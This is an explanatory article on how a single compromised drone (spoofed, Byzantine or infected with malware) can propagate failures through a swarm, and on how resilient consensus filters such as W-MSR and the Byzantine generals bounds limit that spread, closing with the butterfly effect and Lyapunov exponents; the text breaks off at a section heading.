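# Cascading failures in drone swarms when one drone is compromised

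## How a drone swarm coordinates and how one drone can be compromised

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate by sharing their positions and movements or by observing each other, with little or no central control. Engineers want to use swarms for search and rescue, surveillance, delivery and inspecting large areas. Large outdoor flights are fairly recent. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, flew 30 quadcopters that avoided obstacles and each other without a leader or a ground controller. They described this as the largest outdoor swarm of its kind up to then. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, later flew 100 drones and simulated 2,500.

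Each drone in a swarm steers partly by its neighbours, so an error in one can alter the flight of others that are working properly. A compromised drone is one that still takes part in the swarm while its sensors, software or messages are faulty or under an attacker's influence. If one such drone brought down the whole swarm, it would resemble the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance grows into a large one. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the drones' software does with the data they receive and on what has gone wrong in the compromised drone.

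### The control loop

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, divide the work of a decentralised swarm into four steps that every drone repeats throughout the flight. The drone first reads its sensors, chiefly a GPS receiver and an inertial unit, and works out its own position and velocity. It then sends these to the other drones by radio and receives theirs. Next, it calculates how far away each neighbour is and how fast the two are moving relative to one another. Finally, it uses these results and its own goals to compute a command for its next movement.

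Drones in this scheme may observe each other and exchange information, but they neither send nor receive direct control commands. Vásárhelyi and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of flight without central control. A compromised drone therefore does its harm indirectly, by supplying data that the healthy drones' own software turns into a manoeuvre.

The basic loop does little to check those data. Mekdad, Aris and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* that a flight controller cannot distinguish a genuine sensor reading from a false one. If a drone's sensors give a wrong position, the drone sends it in its next message, and every drone that receives the message calculates a wrong distance. Encrypting the message does not help, because the position was already wrong before encryption.

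Drones can also locate their neighbours without radio. Petráček, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Bio-Inspired Compact Swarms of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles without Communication and External Localization*, fitted drones with blinking ultraviolet lamps and cameras that detect them, and flew small groups outdoors among obstacles without any messages. They did this partly for fault tolerance, which they argue suffers badly when a swarm depends on a communication network. A drone in a swarm that exchanges no messages has no position report to falsify, but it can still fly badly, and its neighbours will react to that.

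### Three aims in one command

Each drone's velocity command has to serve three aims that often conflict: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, and staying with the group. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the software computes a separate velocity for each aim and adds them up. When an obstacle lies ahead, the first two velocities have to outweigh the third, or the drone may hit the obstacle while trying to stay with the group.

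The equations that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew make the sum concrete. Each drone's desired velocity is

own direction × flocking speed + repulsion + alignment + walls + obstacles,

and the software cuts the result back if it exceeds the maximum speed. Repulsion acts like a spring that can only push. Inside a set range R, a neighbour at distance r adds a velocity of p(R − r) directly away from it, where p is a constant; beyond R it adds nothing. Alignment reduces the difference in velocity between two drones whenever that difference is larger than they could brake away in the space between them. The equations contain no long-range attraction. Virtual walls around the flight area keep the group together instead.

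A false position can distort this sum. Suppose R is 20 metres and p is 0.1 per second. A neighbour 18 metres away then produces a negligible push of 0.2 metres per second. If an 8-metre error in the neighbour's reported position makes it appear only 10 metres away, the push rises to 1 metre per second, and the healthy drone moves to avoid a neighbour that is still 18 metres away.

The balance between the terms depends on tuning. Vásárhelyi and colleagues set the 2018 model's 11 adjustable parameters with an evolutionary search that ran 15,000 ten-minute simulated flights under ordinary imperfections, namely noise and a one-second communication delay. Yao and colleagues argue that designers in general tune the balance for normal conditions, and that it often breaks down when someone can shift a drone's perceived position at a critical moment.

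The alignment term has a much simpler ancestor, on which a good deal of the theory rests. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, published it in 1995 as a model of moving points with a single rule. Every point travels at the same constant speed. At each time step it takes the average direction of all points within a radius r, itself included, plus a random error:

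θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the heading, the angle brackets stand for the average over the neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the strength of the noise. To average the headings, the model takes their mean sine and mean cosine and finds the corresponding angle. In simulations with many points close together and little noise, all the points ended up moving in the same direction, although the rule favours no direction.

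Suppose a drone on a heading of 10° has two neighbours, on 0° and 20°. Noise aside, the rule leaves it at 10°. Add one more neighbour on 90° and the average jumps to about 27°. Whether a member that never turns will in the end drag the whole group round is a question for the mathematics of averaging, but nothing in the rule would pull the group back to its old course, because the model has no destination. It has no collision avoidance either. Results for the Vicsek model thus carry over to real drones only with care: a goal gives the heading an anchor, and repulsion adds a way for false data to push a drone into something. (The "Vicsek algorithm" that Yao and colleagues test is something else again, namely simulated software based on the 2018 drone model, of which Vicsek was a co-author.)

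### What each kind of group loses

Fleets under central control are at one extreme. They fall outside the definition of a swarm but make a useful comparison. A ground station plans the paths and the drones follow them. Vásárhelyi and colleagues put the Intel and EHang light shows, with more than 1,000 drones each, in this category because the drones either flew pre-programmed trajectories or followed commands from a central controller. A drone that strays in such a show may hit a neighbour, but the others stay on their own paths because they do not steer by it. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) identifies the base station of centrally planned miniature drones as a single point of failure, and *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) warns that the whole system may collapse if its central unit fails. One compromised drone could matter more where the station replans every path from the positions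 the drones report, since the station would then pass the error on to the others.

In a leader-follower group, one drone sets the course. The group can lose a follower and continue, but losing the leader can make the mission fail. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (Pita-Romero, Arias-Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence as the main drawback of the arrangement. Designers can name a backup leader, as in *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025), where the backup takes over immediately after a collision or a loss of contact, and earlier if the leader's software predicts a failure. However, a leader that flies the wrong way while still transmitting normally would seem to trigger neither kind of handover.

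Other groups depend on relays, drones that carry traffic between the rest of the group and the ground. Mekdad and colleagues describe networks in which a single "backbone" drone serves as the gateway, and larger ones with several. The network survives the loss of an ordinary member, but if the only gateway fails, the ground station loses contact with the other drones even though they still work. *Pipe Routing with Topology Control for UAV Networks* (2024) makes the same criticism of relay schemes, and its simulated version sets up a new shortest route when a relay fails. Like the deputy leader, this remedy deals with a drone that goes silent, but a compromised relay that keeps transmitting can drop or delay the messages it should forward.

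A fully decentralised swarm has no member whose loss ends the mission, but every drone acts on its neighbours' data, so any drone can mislead those around it. A milder problem, noted in *LAEI* (2026), is the difficulty of guaranteeing that purely local decisions stay in line with the overall mission. In *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) argue that decentralisation only seems to remove the threat of single points of failure, because interactions can amplify a small local disturbance into a change in the whole system's behaviour. Their argument is about complex systems in general, with examples from power grids and machine learning, so it shows only that such amplification is possible in drone swarms.

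Real designs mix these types. For example, a swarm may fly without a leader but send all its reports home through one gateway. If it loses that gateway, the swarm can still fly but can no longer send reports.

### Five conditions of a bad drone

In the simplest case, a drone crashes, lands or stops transmitting, and its neighbours receive nothing more from it. Because the drone no longer takes part in the swarm, this case is useful mainly as a baseline for the others. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates a swarm of four data-gathering drones, one of which disappears halfway through. The three survivors take over its work and stay connected, but the average age of the collected data rises from 2.93 to 3.82, or about 30 per cent. This result is somewhat optimistic because the planning software in the test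 drops the lost drone from its calculations immediately, whereas a real swarm would first have to detect the loss.

A drone that only partly works, perhaps because it has a weak motor or a radio that loses messages, is harder to deal with. Its reports may be accurate but late, or its movements may lag behind what its neighbours' software assumes. Patchy contact is also hard to tell from a fault, since links between drones are unreliable even in normal conditions, while safe spacing requires each drone to have its neighbours' current states, as *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) observes. Stale data alone can cause a crash. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated flocking at 32 metres per second with a one-second delay, they counted about 3.5 collisions per run on average. The collisions disappeared once the delay fell below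 a second and the radio range was long enough. The delay affected every drone in those runs, so the figure does not measure how much harm a single slow drone would do.

An attacker can also compromise a drone by feeding its sensors false signals. In GPS spoofing, false satellite signals cause the receiver to compute the wrong position. This is possible because civil GPS signals carry neither encryption nor proof of origin. The drone's equipment and software still work as designed, and its messages are authentic, but the position in them is false. According to Yao and colleagues, many detectors built for single drones ignore offsets no larger than normal GPS error. That tolerance is often safe for a drone flying alone, but in a swarm the same offset changes the distances that other drones use to steer.

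A drone may also transmit data that its own software has falsified. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes insider drones that pass the identity check on joining, behave normally for a time, and later falsify sensor data or disrupt the coordination. The check cannot catch them because their identities are genuine. A drone that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different false values to different neighbours, is called a Byzantine drone. By contrast, a drone that is only spoofed normally broadcasts the same wrong position to all its neighbours, which can compare it with distances they measure themselves.

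Malicious code is the broadest form of compromise. Malware in a drone's software or firmware can give an attacker control of the aircraft, according to *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), and the attacker can then make it stop communicating, fly badly or send false data. Malware can also copy itself to other drones, which then become compromised too, whereas a false position misleads a healthy drone only for as long as the false data last. Malware can reach a drone from another member of the networked group or from the ground control station, according to *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025).

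### Cascade, one-step propagation and common cause

When several drones crash together, the wreckage does not show how the failure spread. For example, five drones, A to E, might fly in a line with A in front. Each of the others receives data only from the drone directly ahead and steers by it.

Drone A's GPS position is wrong. B swerves to avoid where A appears to be and hits a tree, while C, D and E have time to correct and fly on. This is one-step propagation, in which a fault in one drone makes a second drone fail but the failure spreads no further.

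If B, misled in the same way, veers towards a hillside, C veers too because it steers by B, even though it receives nothing from A. D then follows C, and E follows D. This is a cascade, a failure that passes from one drone to a second through their coordination, and then to others.

In another flight, radio interference covers the whole area and all five drones lose GPS in the same second. They drift and crash. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same outside cause affects each drone separately. Each would have crashed even if it had been flying alone.

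Coordination contributed to a drone's loss only if the drone would have survived without its neighbours' data. A cascade also requires at least one drone to fail because of another victim, rather than directly because of the compromised drone. The number of losses does not establish either condition. If every drone receives every other drone's position, one false report might make ten drones fail at once without the failure passing from one victim to another. Movement can also spread through a swarm without anything failing. A flock turns at a wall because each drone responds to the next, and a harmful turn spreads through the same links.

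In a five-drone simulation by Yao and colleagues, false GPS data displace drone 4. The software of drone 5, which is uncompromised, steers it towards drone 4 to preserve the formation. This attraction outweighs the avoidance term, and drone 5 hits an obstacle it would otherwise have passed. The researchers call such weaknesses "swarm propagation vulnerabilities", but the example shows only one step of propagation. The crash also depends on an attraction between distant drones that the published 2018 equations leave out, so the 30 real quadcopters would not necessarily have crashed this way.

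A common-cause failure can lead to a cascade. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, consider a single event that disables many drones at once and splits the survivors into groups that cannot contact each other. Some repair methods then move a drone into the place of a lost critical one, which can open a new gap for the next drone to fill. Lin and colleagues warn that under heavy damage, repeated relocation can set off cascaded motion and leave parts of the area uncovered. Malware is a common cause if it reaches every drone from an infected ground station, and a cascade if it hops from drone to drone, though it then spreads through the radio links rather than the steering. Yao and colleagues also mention a drone show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. Based on their description, this was a common-cause failure and is not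 evidence that errors spread between drones.

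## Proofs of how one drone can steer a group and how filtering limits it

The alignment rule in flocking models is an example of consensus, in which drones agree on a value, such as a heading, speed or meeting point, by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. Researchers have proved how far one bad member can pull the others and under what conditions a simple filter prevents this. The proofs concern abstract nodes that each hold a number and exchange it with other nodes. They do not model flight or collisions, so they apply only to the averaging part of a drone's software.

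### One drone that never updates

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, write the usual averaging rule as

xᵢ[t+1] = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ[t]

Here xᵢ[t] is the value drone i holds in round t, and the sum runs over drone i and every neighbour it receives from. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number α. The simplest choice weights every value equally, at 1/(1 + d) for a drone with d neighbours.

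Suppose four drones are settling on a meeting point along a line, and each receives from the other three, so that every weight is 1/4. Three of them start at 0 m. The fourth reports 10 m in every round and ignores what it receives. The three healthy drones always hold the same value x, and their next value is

(3x + 10)/4 = 0.75x + 2.5

The healthy drones' distance from 10 m therefore shrinks by a quarter each round, and after t rounds they are at x = 10(1 − 0.75ᵗ). They reach 2.5 m after one round, 4.4 m after two, 6.8 m after four and about 9 m after eight.

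The same thing happens in any fixed network in which the fourth drone's value can reach all the others, directly or through other drones. Let D be the largest distance between a healthy drone's value and the fixed one. A drone that receives the fixed value directly gives it a weight of at least α, so after one round its own distance is at most (1 − α)D. A drone two links away gives a weight of at least α to that shifted value, so after two rounds its distance is at most (1 − α²)D. Continuing outwards, the argument covers a swarm of n drones within n − 1 rounds, after which the largest distance is at most (1 − αⁿ⁻¹)D. Repeating the argument shows that this distance tends to zero, even for drones that never receive the fixed value directly.

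A bigger swarm only delays the result. If n drones all receive from each other, the remaining distance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each round. Ten drones need about 22 rounds to cover 90% of the distance. A hundred drones need about 230 rounds, or 23 seconds at ten updates per second.

A stubborn agent is a member that never updates its value. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) studies such agents because they may be malfunctioning or trying to influence the network. Under linear averaging, the final state depends only on the stubborn agents, even if there is just one. Two stubborn drones with different values prevent full agreement, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that the others still settle at fixed values. If two of the four drones hold 0 m and 10 m, the other two end at 5 m.

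A compromised drone can also keep changing the value it reports. If it reports a point 1 m further on in each round, the other three end up following at the same speed, 4 m behind. Engineers use this effect on purpose in leader-follower groups, and *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) notes that the literature uses the terms "stubborn agents" or "leaders" depending on the context. The averaging rule does not distinguish between a leader and a compromised drone.

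This influence is strong, but it is steady and predictable, and it isn't chaos. Had the three healthy drones started at 1 m instead of 0 m, the difference between the two cases would be 0.75 m after one round, 0.1 m after eight and eventually nothing. In a chaotic system it would grow. A stubborn value of 10.01 m instead of 10 m changes the outcome by only 1 cm. The stubborn drone wins because it repeats the same pull in every round while nothing pulls it back. Averaging cannot amplify an error either, since each new value lies between the lowest and the highest of the values that went into it. (Real aircraft respond with a lag, which can make an error grow along a line of drones, but that is a matter of how they fly.)

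A drone with its own goal is harder to steer. Suppose each healthy drone gives 20 per cent of the weight to its original value of 0 m in every round and 80 per cent to the group's average. The healthy drones then settle where x = 0.8(0.75x + 2.5), which is 5 m. This is half the error they would have if they gave no weight to their original value.

### The Byzantine generals

Healthy drones can try to expose a bad one by comparing what each of them received from it, but this takes more members than one would expect. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem in terms of generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

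Three generals cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received an order to retreat has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sends both orders, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things.

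Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by contradiction. Suppose some procedure allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Each of three generals could then play the parts of f members, and the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. The bound is the same even if the generals only need approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other.

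A group of four, made up of a commander and three lieutenants, can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three versions are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision.

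The bound assumes that a sender can put anything in a message, including false claims about what others sent. Unforgeable signatures prevent those false claims, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure with signed messages that works for any number of traitors. But they note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, in which case a solution can guarantee only that everyone uses the same one. A spoofed drone is such a device. Its neighbours all receive the same false position, so they find no contradiction when they compare messages.

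### Discarding the extremes

The generals' method also needs many messages. One order takes 9 messages among four members, and 156 among seven if the group must withstand two traitors. If each of the seven has a value to share, one decision takes 1,092 messages. The method for unsigned messages also assumes that every message arrives, which drone radios cannot guarantee.

LeBlanc and colleagues use a filter that needs no relayed messages. They call it W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer first sets f, the largest number of bad neighbours that a drone should be able to tolerate. In every round, each healthy drone then takes these steps:

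1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values larger than its own, it discards the f largest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. Among the values smaller than its own, it discards the f smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. It averages its own value with the values that remain.

A drone never discards its own value. It also does not need to know anything about the wider network or work out which neighbour is bad, and *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) names this as the method's main advantage.

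This example again has four drones, all receiving from each other. The healthy ones hold 0, 1 and 2, the bad one reports 10, and f is 1.

| Own value | Values received | Discarded | Averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 10 | 10 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 10 | 0 and 10 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 10 | 0 and 10 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |

Plain averaging would have moved all three drones to 3.25 and then on to 10. With the filter, the two at 1.5 stay there in later rounds, and the third joins them.

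With the filter, a false value cannot pull a healthy drone outside the range of healthy values. If a value above every healthy one survived the filter, the drone would already have discarded f values at least as large. All f + 1 values would lie above the healthy range, so they would have to come from f + 1 compromised neighbours, but there are at most f. The same reasoning holds at the lower end. This part of the guarantee does not depend on the shape of the network.

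### When a filtered group still agrees

Nodes can stay within the range without ever agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes, none of them bad, in which the filter alone prevents agreement. The nodes form two groups of four, and each node receives values from the other three in its own group and from exactly two in the other group. One group starts at one value and the other group at a different one, and f is 2. Each node discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no node ever changes its value.

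The network is well connected by the usual measure, since at least five of its eight nodes would have to be removed to disconnect it. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a different property, robustness. They call a set of nodes r-reachable if at least one node in it receives from at least r nodes outside it. A network is r-robust if at least one of any two non-overlapping sets is r-reachable. The eight-node network is not 3-robust, because no node in either group of four has three neighbours outside its group.

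A single well-placed node is little help if it is the bad one, so a stricter version of the property, (r, s)-robustness, requires more of them. Given two non-overlapping sets of nodes, a node qualifies if it receives from at least r nodes outside its own set. The network is (r, s)-robust if, for every such pair of sets, every node in one of the sets qualifies or at least s nodes qualify in the two sets together.

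With these definitions, LeBlanc and colleagues state when the filter brings all healthy nodes of a fixed network to a common value within their original range:

| What bad nodes send | Where there are at most f of them | Condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| The same value to all neighbours | In the whole network | (f+1, f+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| The same value to all neighbours | Among the neighbours of any healthy node | (2f+1)-robust: sufficient; (f+1)-robust: necessary |
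| Possibly different values to different neighbours | In either of these places | Links among healthy nodes alone are (f+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |

They credit earlier work by Vaidya and others for the part of the last row that covers at most f bad nodes in the whole network. A better proof of sufficiency cannot close the gap in the second row, because for every f they construct a 2f-robust network in which the filter fails.

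The proof of the first row is by contradiction. Suppose the healthy values never meet, so that the highest and the lowest settle at two different limits. Consider the set of nodes near the upper limit and the set near the lower one. If the network is (f+1, f+1)-robust, at least one healthy node in these sets receives values from f + 1 or more nodes outside its own set. Those values all lie on the same side of the node's own value, and it discards at most f values from each side, so at least one enters its average and moves its value a definite distance towards the middle. By the same argument, another healthy node leaves one of the sets in each further round. After finitely many rounds one set contains no healthy nodes, which contradicts the assumption that healthy values settle at both limits.

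In a fully connected swarm, the conditions reduce to a minimum number of drones. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a fully connected network of n nodes is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up, and that no network of that size is more robust. If bad drones send everyone the same value, f + 1 must not exceed this limit, which requires at least 2f + 1 drones. If they can send different values, the n − f healthy drones must be (f+1)-robust among themselves, which requires at least 3f + 1 drones, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem. A swarm therefore needs fewer drones to withstand a spoofed drone that broadcasts one wrong position than to withstand a Byzantine one.

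Such proofs are worth checking carefully, because Lamport and colleagues wrote that they knew of no area in computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, have since verified W-MSR with Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. The theorem is therefore very unlikely to be wrong, and any doubt about using it on drones is about whether they meet its assumptions.

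### What the filter costs

The first assumption is f, the limit on bad drones, which the designer has to guess before the flight. If the worked example has a second bad drone at 10 and f stays at 1, each healthy drone discards one 10 and keeps the other. The three healthy drones move to 3.25, 4.33 and 4.33 in the first round and eventually converge to 10, as they would under plain averaging. One spoofing signal that reaches several drones could push the number of bad drones above f. Setting f high as a precaution causes a different problem, because each drone may then discard up to 2f healthy values. The eight-node network that freezes at f = 2, for example, can withstand a bad node at f = 1.

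Discarding healthy data also shifts the result. Without the bad drone, the healthy values 0, 1 and 2 would have averaged to 1. With the filter, the group ends at 1.5, because the drones discarded only the false 10 from the high end, while two of them discarded a genuine 0 from the low end.

A false value inside the healthy range can have a larger effect. If the bad drone reports 2 in every round, the three healthy ones end at about 1.58. Its effect is limited here because the healthy values soon converge below 2, and the filter then discards the false value as extreme. LeBlanc and colleagues say that in a larger simulated network, a bad node could still steer the group to any value in the healthy range by holding that value. They accept this as part of the definition, which requires only agreement somewhere in the range. The possible bias depends on the width of the range. If healthy headings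 differ by 2°, the bias cannot exceed 2°, but if drones propose meeting points 200 m apart, it could approach 200 m. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) sets the stricter goal of reaching the value that the legitimate robots would have reached without the malicious ones, and has them rely on trust in particular neighbours.

Filtering also requires enough links between drones. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes a trade-off in which the algorithm needs little computation but the network must be robust. LeBlanc and colleagues' results imply that every node has at least 2f neighbours in a network that meets the first condition in the table, though having that many does not guarantee robustness. They also show how to build such a network by starting with a small robust one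 and having each new member receive from at least 2f + 1 existing members. For 30 drones and f = 2, one could start with five fully connected drones and give each of the other 25 five links. That makes 135 two-way links, compared with 435 if every drone were linked to every other. Tolerating the largest possible number of bad drones requires far more links. Nine drones can withstand four that broadcast false values only if every drone receives from all the others. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach maximum robustness with the fewest possible links.

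*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that resilient consensus needs fewer direct links when nodes can use values relayed from several hops away, though values from different distances may arrive at different times. The theorems give no useful guarantee for very sparse networks. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) considers networks where every agent has three neighbours and finds no useful level of robustness. In a simulation with two malicious agents, a rule that keeps some weight on each agent's own starting value, like the anchor described above, did better than W-MSR.

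Checking a network is also hard, because a direct check examines every pair of non-overlapping sets of drones, about 2.4 million pairs for 14 drones and some 100 trillion for 30. A designer can avoid this check by building the network using a known method, but in a flying swarm the links depend on which drones are within radio range of each other.

Positions are harder to filter because they have two or three coordinates and the filter handles single numbers. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) calls it naive to filter each coordinate separately. If three healthy drones propose meeting points at (0, 0), (5, 5) and (10, 10), all on a diagonal street, separate filtering guarantees only that each coordinate of the result lies between 0 and 10. The result could be (9, 1), which may be inside a building. Methods that keep the result within the region spanned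 by the healthy points need more links between drones. According to *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), an earlier method of this type needs a ((d+1)f+1)-robust network for d coordinates and f bad drones. With three coordinates and one bad drone, the network must be 5-robust, which is impossible with fewer than nine drones. The 2025 paper proposes an algorithm with a weaker requirement.

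Drones can also apply the filter when computing flight commands. In *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020), each drone discards extreme positions, then computes its command from its neighbours' relative positions and velocities. A (2f+1)-robust network is sufficient for this to work. Filtering could be dangerous for collision avoidance, because the neighbour with the most extreme position may be the one about to hit the drone. If designers therefore leave the repulsion term unfiltered, a false position can still push a healthy drone aside, even when the theorems' guarantees about averaging hold.

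### Swarms whose links change

Drones move, so a robust network may not stay robust. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that filtering still works if the gaps between robust rounds never exceed a fixed length, provided the bad nodes send everyone the same value. They simulated a network of 14 nodes in which the best-connected node was malicious. That node drove the others outside the range of their original values under plain averaging, but not under W-MSR. When they removed about half of the links at random in nine out of every ten rounds, the group using W-MSR still reached agreement, but more slowly.

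That result does not show how a moving swarm can regain robustness on schedule. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) makes robustness part of the flight controller by using a control barrier function, which constrains each movement command so that a chosen quantity does not fall below a threshold. In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, Lee and Panagou (2025) criticize earlier controllers of this kind for requiring each robot to know the state of the whole network, which it has to estimate from messages that may be false.

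Lee and Panagou replace robustness, which they note is NP-hard to compute, with a neighbour count that each robot can make for itself. They prove that W-MSR works if at most f robots in the whole group send false values and every healthy robot always has at least f + n/2 neighbours, with n/2 rounded down. Their controller changes each robot's intended velocity as little as possible while keeping enough neighbours in range and avoiding collisions.

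The simpler approach requires more links. In a swarm of 30 with f = 2, each healthy drone needs 17 neighbours, whereas the constructed network of 135 links gives an average of nine. Each healthy drone must therefore keep more than half of the swarm within radio range, which rules out long columns and widely spread search patterns. The proof also assumes that bad robots falsify only their messages and otherwise fly like the rest. Lee and Panagou justify this by arguing that an attacker would want to avoid detection, and they leave combined physical and message attacks to future work. A drone with a spoofed receiver may well break the assumption, because it steers by the same false position that it reports. Lee and Panagou tested the controller in simulation.

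Lee and Panagou's second paper, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), examines what can still be achieved when the network is not robust enough. Followers should adopt a value supplied by several leaders, some of which may be bad. Before each update, the drones run a quick check to determine which of them are active. Leaders start as active, and a follower becomes active once at least 2f + 1 of its neighbours are. The drones repeat this step until activation has had time to spread through the whole group. Active followers then share their values and apply the W-MSR filter, while inactive ones send nothing and keep their current value.

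This keeps unreliable values from spreading out of the poorly connected part of the swarm. Lee and Panagou prove that if no drone has more than f bad neighbours, every healthy follower that keeps becoming active converges to the leaders' value once that value stops changing, however the links change. In their simulations, part of the group still followed the leaders where standard algorithms failed. The first follower to join needs 2f + 1 active neighbours, so if f = 1 and none of those neighbours is a bad drone, it has to hear from three leaders. Bad drones can affect which followers converge by misreporting whether they are active. For the followers that are left out, the theorem guarantees only that their values stay within the healthy range. If the value is a heading, a drone that keeps its old heading while its neighbours turn may lose the group or fly across their path.

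## The butterfly effect and the growth of small disturbances

Averaging alone cannot enlarge an error, but drones in flight also steer away from each other, respond late and change neighbours. Any of these can make a small error grow as it spreads. The butterfly effect is one form of such growth, and its mathematical definition is precise enough for researchers to look for it in models of flocks.

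### Lorenz and sensitive dependence

The idea of the butterfly effect comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied equations in which the present state completely determines the future. He showed that if such a system stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern, it is ordinarily unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly may eventually become considerably different. This property is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. His example was a set of three equations for convection in a layer of fluid.

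Two features of these systems matter for swarms: they stay within bounds, and their equations are nonlinear. Two drones that fly off on slightly different headings also end up far apart, but they are not confined within bounds, and the gap grows in proportion to time only because they keep flying. Lorenz noted that a linear system with friction settles into a constant state under a constant push. The averaging rule is linear, so a stubborn drone's constant push cannot make it chaotic.

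In his talk *Predictability* (1972), Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. He left the question unanswered but offered two propositions. If one flap can help to cause a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others. And if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that tiny disturbances do not make tornadoes more or less frequent over the years, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

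His evidence that the atmosphere is unstable came mostly from pairs of computer simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Small errors in large weather patterns doubled in about three days, while errors in details such as the positions of individual clouds doubled in hours or less. Growth slowed as the errors became larger.

### Measuring the growth

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two almost identical starting states move apart. If the initial difference is δ₀, the difference after time t is roughly

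δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

A positive exponent in a bounded system indicates chaos, and a negative one means differences die out. An error that doubles every three days has an exponent of about 0.23 per day. In the earlier example with one stubborn drone, differences shrank by a quarter each round, which gives an exponent of about −0.29 per round.

Suppose a swarm has a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.5 per step, and two of its flights differ only in that one drone starts 1 cm further to the left. The difference between the flights grows a thousandfold, to 10 m, in ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14 steps. Reducing the initial difference to 1 mm delays this by fewer than five steps.

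The calculation is only a rough guide. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress that the formula holds only for infinitesimal differences. In a simple system, this means the difference must stay much smaller than the range over which the system moves. Ten metres is not small in a swarm 50 m across, so the growth would probably slow before the difference became that large. Valadão and colleagues also note that a disturbance may shrink before it starts to grow exponentially.

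Some physicists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for a stronger effect that Lorenz described in 1969, in which even the most precise measurements cannot extend a forecast beyond a fixed time. Tim Palmer, who calls this "the real butterfly effect", said in a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2017) that the popular term is a misnomer. The stronger effect depends on motion at many scales, as in turbulent air, where errors in small eddies spread to larger ones. A few dozen drones have no comparable range of scales, so the ordinary definition applies here.

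### The exponent of a simple flock

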